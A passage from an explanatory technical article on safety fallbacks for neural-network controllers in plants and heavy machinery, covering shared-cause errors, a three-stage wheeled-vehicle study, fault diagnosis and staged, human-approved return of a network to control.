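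Even then, the networks may share sensors, training data, a faulty simulator or a processor. Suppose a tenth of the reactor network's errors have a cause that also affects the tank's network. Then *p* is 90%, and transferring only the reactor group has lower expected losses than full withdrawal only if the monitor catches at least 92% of the errors that spread in time. Separate thermometers, separate processors and training data from different periods would reduce the fraction of errors with shared causes, but engineers would have to measure by how much.

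### A heavy machine with three stages

Shahna and Mattila (2025), in *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, tested a similar sequence on a real heavy wheeled vehicle, stepping down from neural networks to a conventional controller and then to shutdown. The vehicle (the paper gives its weight as both 6,000 kg and 4,836 kg) steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. Each side has its own network, trained on a million recorded samples, which converts the desired wheel speed into a motor speed.

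If a wheel speed is off by more than about 0.02 m/s, a robust adaptive controller replaces the network. This controller needs no model of the machine and strengthens its corrections as the error grows. If the error exceeds about 0.04 m/s under this controller, the machine shuts down. Both limits are higher while the machine gets up to speed.

| Test | Controller | Disturbance | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
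| Circle | Networks | None | Errors stayed within the narrow band for 200 seconds |
| Circle | Adaptive controller | Motor command raised by 8% at 130 seconds | Errors were larger but stayed within the wider band |
| S-shaped path | Networks, then adaptive controller | Motor command raised by 15% at 82 seconds | The adaptive controller took over and recovered by about 84 seconds |

The third test shows a working takeover on heavy equipment, which most designs of this kind have not demonstrated. (The paper says the switch happened at 80.001 seconds, before the disturbance, which is presumably a typo for 82.001.) But no test reached the shutdown stage, and the injected fault was a disturbance to the motor commands while the networks were working correctly. A wrong network command would trigger the same switch once the wheel speed changed, but in a two-tonne reactor it would take much longer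 to produce a detectable change. *Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Shahna, 2025) listed the paper as an unpublished manuscript.

The rule about linked outputs also applies to the machine. Its two sides have separate networks, and the published algorithm checks each side separately. But if one side stopped while the other kept driving, the machine would swing round, so a shutdown has to cover both sides.

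After a switch to the adaptive controller, the networks stay off for the rest of the session, which avoids having to decide when to turn one back on. Shahna and Mattila expect that controller to keep the machine working, though less accurately, until somebody can service it.

### Letting the network back

After a channel fault, an electrician repairs the wire and the module tests it, but an unexplained wrong command may leave nothing to repair. A restart loads the same weights. Engineers can begin by running the measurements recorded just before the withdrawal through a clean copy of the network on another computer.

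- If the clean copy gives different commands, the original computer or its stored weights were probably damaged. New hardware and a fresh copy of the weights may be enough.
- If it gives the same commands and the measurements were wrong, the fault is in a sensor or its wiring.
- If it gives the same wrong commands from correct measurements, the fault is in the mapping, and it will return whenever the situation does. The engineers have to retrain the network or keep it out of that situation, and then repeat the tests for every hazard.

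Next, the network can run without authority over the plant. It receives live measurements, and engineers compare its commands with those of the conventional loops and with the filter's rule. The Japanese distillation column went through a similar stage before its controller took over the valves. By the rule applied earlier to the column's year of operation, engineers need 300 batches without an unacceptable command to show that fewer than 1% of batches contain one. At ten hours per batch, this takes about four months. The engineers should also simulate the situation that caused the withdrawal, because it may not recur in that time.

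This stage can't show how the plant would behave under the network's control, because the conventional loops are controlling it. It can also make a good network look bad. The fully open feed command at 47.5 °C was absurd, but the vessel got that cold only because the network's feed commands had no effect.

The network therefore needs a stage with limited authority. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) proposes combining the two controllers' commands by weight, because sudden switches can upset sensitive equipment such as pacemakers. If the reactor's network starts with a weight of 0.05, it can move each valve by at most 0.05 from the conventional setting. In the worst case, with more feed and less coolant, the temperature the vessel could reach if all its reactant reacted would rise by an extra

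(2 × 0.05 + 0.05) / 20 = 0.0075 K per second,

or 4.5 K in ten minutes. That gives an operator time to notice.

Blending a bad command from the network with a safe one from the conventional loops can still give an unsafe command if the network's weight is too high. Suppose the conventional loops set coolant to 0.5 and feed to 0.4, while the network proposes 0.2 and 0.6. An equal blend gives 0.35 and 0.5. This breaks the rule that coolant minus twice the feed must be at least −0.5, because 0.35 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.65. To satisfy the rule, the network's weight must stay below about 0.29.

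The permanent limits and the filter must therefore stay on during the return and afterwards. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a controller trained behind a filter may come to depend on it. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), after the filter was removed, one such controller collided in 98.3% of simulated episodes and another, trained with a different algorithm, in 8.0%.

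Phan and colleagues return control to the network automatically when the plant is far enough from danger. Their rule checks the plant's state, not whether anyone has corrected the network, so it suits brief takeovers better than unexplained faults. After an unexplained fault, a person should approve each increase in the network's weight. If another takeover follows and nobody can explain it, the network should stay off until engineers have retrained it.
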